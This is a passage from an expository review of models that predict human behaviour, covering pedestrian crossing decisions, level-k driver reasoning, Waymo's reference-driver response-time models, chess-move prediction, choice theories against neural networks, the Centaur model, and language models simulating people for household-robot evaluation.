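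Pedestrians also make a systematic error about speed. When two cars are the same number of seconds away, people are often more willing to cross in front of the faster one, although it would do more harm. A car 4.6 seconds away is 64 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour but only 38 metres away at 30. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), a simulated pedestrian with imprecise vision made this error at 4.6 seconds while otherwise choosing as well as it could, but one that simply disliked cars looming larger did not. This supports resource rationality, because the model produces the error from limited eyesight, without a separate bias.

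*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several lanes of moving traffic. Its simulated pedestrian sees nearby cars imprecisely, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds and needs about 0.35 seconds to change its movement. It learned by trial and error to stop, walk, run or step back, and it reproduced ten patterns that earlier studies had found in people, such as accepting shorter gaps after a long wait and crossing lane by lane in dense traffic. Developers can use such a model to train a car's software in dangerous situations that recordings seldom contain. Because the model was compared with people on general patterns, it is less clear how accurately it would predict a particular pedestrian.

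The review by Bontje and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the psychology improves predictions. Of the seven publications that compared accumulating evidence with responding at a fixed level of danger, five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the fixed level. But in one study a statistical regression predicted the timing of braking better than an accumulation model did, and in another a neural network predicted pedestrians' crossings about as well. Only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on new data or conditions, and only seven used or referred to records of real traffic. The review also shares an author with 23 of the publications.

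### Drivers who think about other drivers

In gap-acceptance experiments, the oncoming car usually follows a fixed programme, but on a real road each driver tries to guess what the other will do. Game theorists often assume that such guessing ends in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Level-k models assume instead that people reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, and a driver at each higher level chooses the best response to drivers one level below.

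*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes a level-0 driver as an aggressive one who assumes that everyone else will yield. If two cars reach an intersection together, the levels then alternate:

| Level | Expects the other driver to | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yield | Go |
| 1 | Go | Wait |
| 2 | Wait | Go |
| 3 | Go | Wait |

Two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers both go and may collide. A driver who goes first may be reckless or may have thought carefully about the other driver, and a car cannot tell which from a record of that one intersection. It would need to see the driver in situations where the two kinds of driver act differently.

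*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) cites game experiments in which level-2 or level-3 reasoning described people better than Nash equilibrium did, and suggests that an automated car need not reason beyond level 4. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cites experiments in which people reached at most level 3, but notes that this may depend on the game, and neither paper's limit comes from observing drivers.

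Researchers have also used traffic recordings to check and set up simulations. *Driver Modeling* compares its simulated drivers statistically with recorded traffic. *Act to Reason* (2021), in which drivers can change their reasoning level as they merge, uses recordings from a Californian motorway to lay out the road and set limits on the simulated drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still describes estimating the mix of levels from real traffic as something researchers could do. Until they do, the assumption that drivers reason to a limited depth is plausible but has mostly indirect support.

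### Waymo's models of human response time

The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) judges its software against models of human drivers. The software should avoid any crash that a sober driver watching the road would have avoided. The older of its two main models is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

NIEON replaces a fixed reaction time with one that depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the clock starts when something surprising begins, such as the car ahead braking for no visible reason. The time from then until the danger is unmistakable is the ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes:

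response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

If the danger becomes clear within 0.2 seconds, the model driver responds after about 0.7 seconds. If the danger takes 3 seconds to become clear, the driver responds after about 2 seconds. A traditional fixed reaction time of 1.25 seconds would be too slow for the sudden emergency and too fast for the gradual one. The evidence is useful because it comes from real emergencies, where drivers had far more to lose than in any laboratory, but with only 36 events, the relationship between the two times remains quite uncertain.

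The researchers left out drivers who had looked away from the road or were drowsy. That suits a standard for good driving, but predictions about the driver behind a car must allow for inattention. The company makes the standard stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users by shortening the model's response time. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON as the standard in reconstructions of fatal collisions.

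NIEON covers mainly when a driver responds. The newer model, ReD (for Reference Driver), also covers whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the research model on which it rests. The simulated driver begins with a plan and assumes that other road users will follow the rules. It then repeats these steps:

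1. It estimates the other car's movement from the size of the car's image and how fast that image is growing. It misses growth that is too slow for a person to notice.
2. It imagines several paths that the other car might take, favouring those that obey the rules unless the car has already broken them.
3. It measures how badly its current plan would turn out and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
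4. If the total reaches a threshold, it searches a limited number of new plans and takes the best. Otherwise it continues with the old one.

The model allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals. Schumann and colleagues adjusted its parameters by hand to match data on how people respond to a car braking ahead and an oncoming car swerving into their lane. They then tested it with the same parameters on a car that fails to yield at an intersection, which is a stronger test than fitting each scenario separately. Bontje and colleagues report that the model largely matched people there, and that without the running total it responded much faster than people do. But the other car in these scenarios never reacts to the driver, so the results do not show how well the model would describe two road users adjusting to each other.

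### Chess moves and chess clocks

Online chess provides more data than traffic studies do, and it records each player's rating and the time on the clock at each move. For *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions of a neural network called Maia, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Maia predicted about half of people's moves, more than ordinary chess programs did, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on.

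Maia uses behaviour cloning with enough data to work well, and unlike β it can capture systematic errors. Beginners often prefer one particular bad move because it looks good. Maia can learn which bad moves players of a given strength tend to make, without a theory of why they make them, because its training data includes many thousands of people facing similar positions. No comparable archive exists for tasks such as stacking cups beside a robot arm.

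Maia's training data also left out the fastest games and the moves players made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts the decisions that time pressure affects most.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) did include the time players had left in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They studied chess endgames that computers have solved completely, so they could identify every mistake with certainty. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes better than either the player's rating or the time available. A simple measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that throw away a win or a draw. In some positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. If the same holds at the cup table, a robot may predict its partner's next error better from the arrangement of the cups than from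 the partner's skill or time pressure.

Chess players choose how long to think, so the records cannot directly show what extra time does. Players tend to spend longest on the hardest positions, where they also make the most mistakes, so simply comparing thinking time with mistakes could suggest that thinking makes people play worse. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation*, estimated how much a position rewards further thought. As resource rationality predicts, people thought longer where thinking helped more, and this pattern was clearer among stronger players. An experiment that assigns time limits at random is still the cleaner way to measure the effect of a deadline.

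### How much data a theory saves

Researchers have compared psychological theories with machine learning most directly on choices between gambles. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest in which teams received data on 90 pairs of gambles and predicted how often people would choose each option in new pairs. Psychological models generally beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known mental shortcuts. Each pair was described by 11 numbers, so a program without a theory had only about eight examples per number. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly ordinary machine learning beat the psychological theories.

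Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to search for the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility curve but had to use the true probabilities. For prospect theory, it could also learn any curve for distorting those probabilities. The least restricted network could use all the features of both gambles in any way.

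When trained on all the data, the unrestricted network predicted decisions better than every existing psychological theory. With enough data, even the networks restricted to a classic theory beat the best formulas that psychologists and economists had written for it. So part of the older theories' error came from the curves researchers chose, such as the power functions in prospect theory, and part came from the theories' structure.

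Peterson and colleagues also built a model that combines several classic theories. It matched the unrestricted network and reached high accuracy with far less data. Theory is therefore still useful when data are plentiful, mainly because it reduces the amount of data the model needs. A robot could start from a model trained on thousands of other people and adjust a few parameters for a new partner, but only if those people faced a similar enough task. Choosing between gambles on a screen may not be similar enough to building towers.

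A large network can also help improve a theory. Ho and Griffiths describe work by Mayank Agrawal and colleagues on the Moral Machine, a website that collected more than 10 million judgements about whom a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable collision. The researchers trained a network on the judgements and looked for cases where it predicted people's answers much better than a simple, readable model. They added the missing features to the readable model and repeated the process until the two were about equally accurate. The judgements had no consequences for the people who made them, so even 10 million cannot show what the same people would do when driving.

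### One model for many experiments

Peterson and colleagues studied one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many kinds with a single model called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions, what each person saw and what they chose. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Llama, an existing language model, on this collection to predict the next choice in each transcript.

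Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data was not used to train it. Centaur gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for those tasks and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure, and in some tasks unlike those in its training data.

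Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy is good evidence of how the mind works. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that a model can predict people's choices while working completely differently from the human mind. For example, Centaur can remember far longer strings of digits than a person can. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks*, removed task information from the text given to Centaur. It still predicted choices well in some experiments, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in each person's earlier choices, such as a tendency to keep pressing the same button.

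That shortcut may work for a partner who repeats a familiar job, but not once the job changes. Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to find better explanations. They compared it with a readable model of how people choose between products, looked for choices that only Centaur predicted, and revised the readable model to predict them too, much as Agrawal and colleagues had done.

A robot that plans several steps ahead has to predict a series of its partner's choices. In the usual test, Centaur is given the person's real earlier choices before each prediction, so an error on one choice does not affect the next. A simulated partner has to continue from its own choices. When Namazova and colleagues (2025) ran Centaur this way in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, its behaviour differed systematically from people's, even though it was accurate when predicting one step at a time.

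### Language models as simulated people

A general language model can also simulate human choices without special training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this on the gambles that Peterson and colleagues collected. They asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices or to choose as a person would. The models' answers followed the higher average payoff more closely than people's real choices did.

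The models were much better at explaining why somebody had made a choice. Their explanations closely resembled those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A designer could easily find such a simulated person convincing because it behaves as people expect others to behave. Developers have since replaced the models that Liu and colleagues tested, so current models may behave differently, but the finding is still a reason to check them against real choices before relying on them.

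Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, used a language model to simulate someone living with a household robot that fetches and puts away objects without being asked. Researchers had usually tested such robots by replaying a fixed record of a person's day and checking whether the robot's actions matched what the person did later. The recorded person never responds to the robot, so if it puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the person still picks the bowl up from the right one.

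Patel and Chernova let the robot's actions change a simulated home. They used two kinds of simulated user, both based on several weeks of typical routines in three households. A scripted user followed the routine, skipped anything the robot had done and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. For the other, a language model decided whether to accept each robot action, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The accuracy score below combines how often the robot's help was right with how much of the possible help it gave, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the share of the user's usual actions that the robot saved.

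| Robot's method | Accuracy, replay | Accuracy, scripted user | Accuracy, language-model user | Actions saved, scripted user | Actions saved, language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 17% | 2% |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 20% | −160% |
| GAP (new) | – | 0.45 | 0.39 | 31% | 18% |

The older methods failed because their mistakes accumulated. When the robot misplaced an object, it left the home in a state it had not learned about, so it made more mistakes. Every five days, it retrained on a record that included these mistakes. Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, first works out what the user is trying to do, such as making breakfast, and learns not to repeat actions the user has just undone.

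Explaining the drop from the replay to the scripted user requires no theory about people, because the drop appears as soon as the robot's mistakes have consequences. The difference between the two simulated users is harder to interpret. STREAK saves a fifth of the scripted user's work, but creates so much extra work for the language-model user that this user would be far better off without it. Real people might react like either of these users, or become annoyed and switch the robot off, which neither simulated user can do. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users are still needed to check the simulation. Routines collected before the robot arrives cannot show how the household will respond to it, however many weeks they cover.
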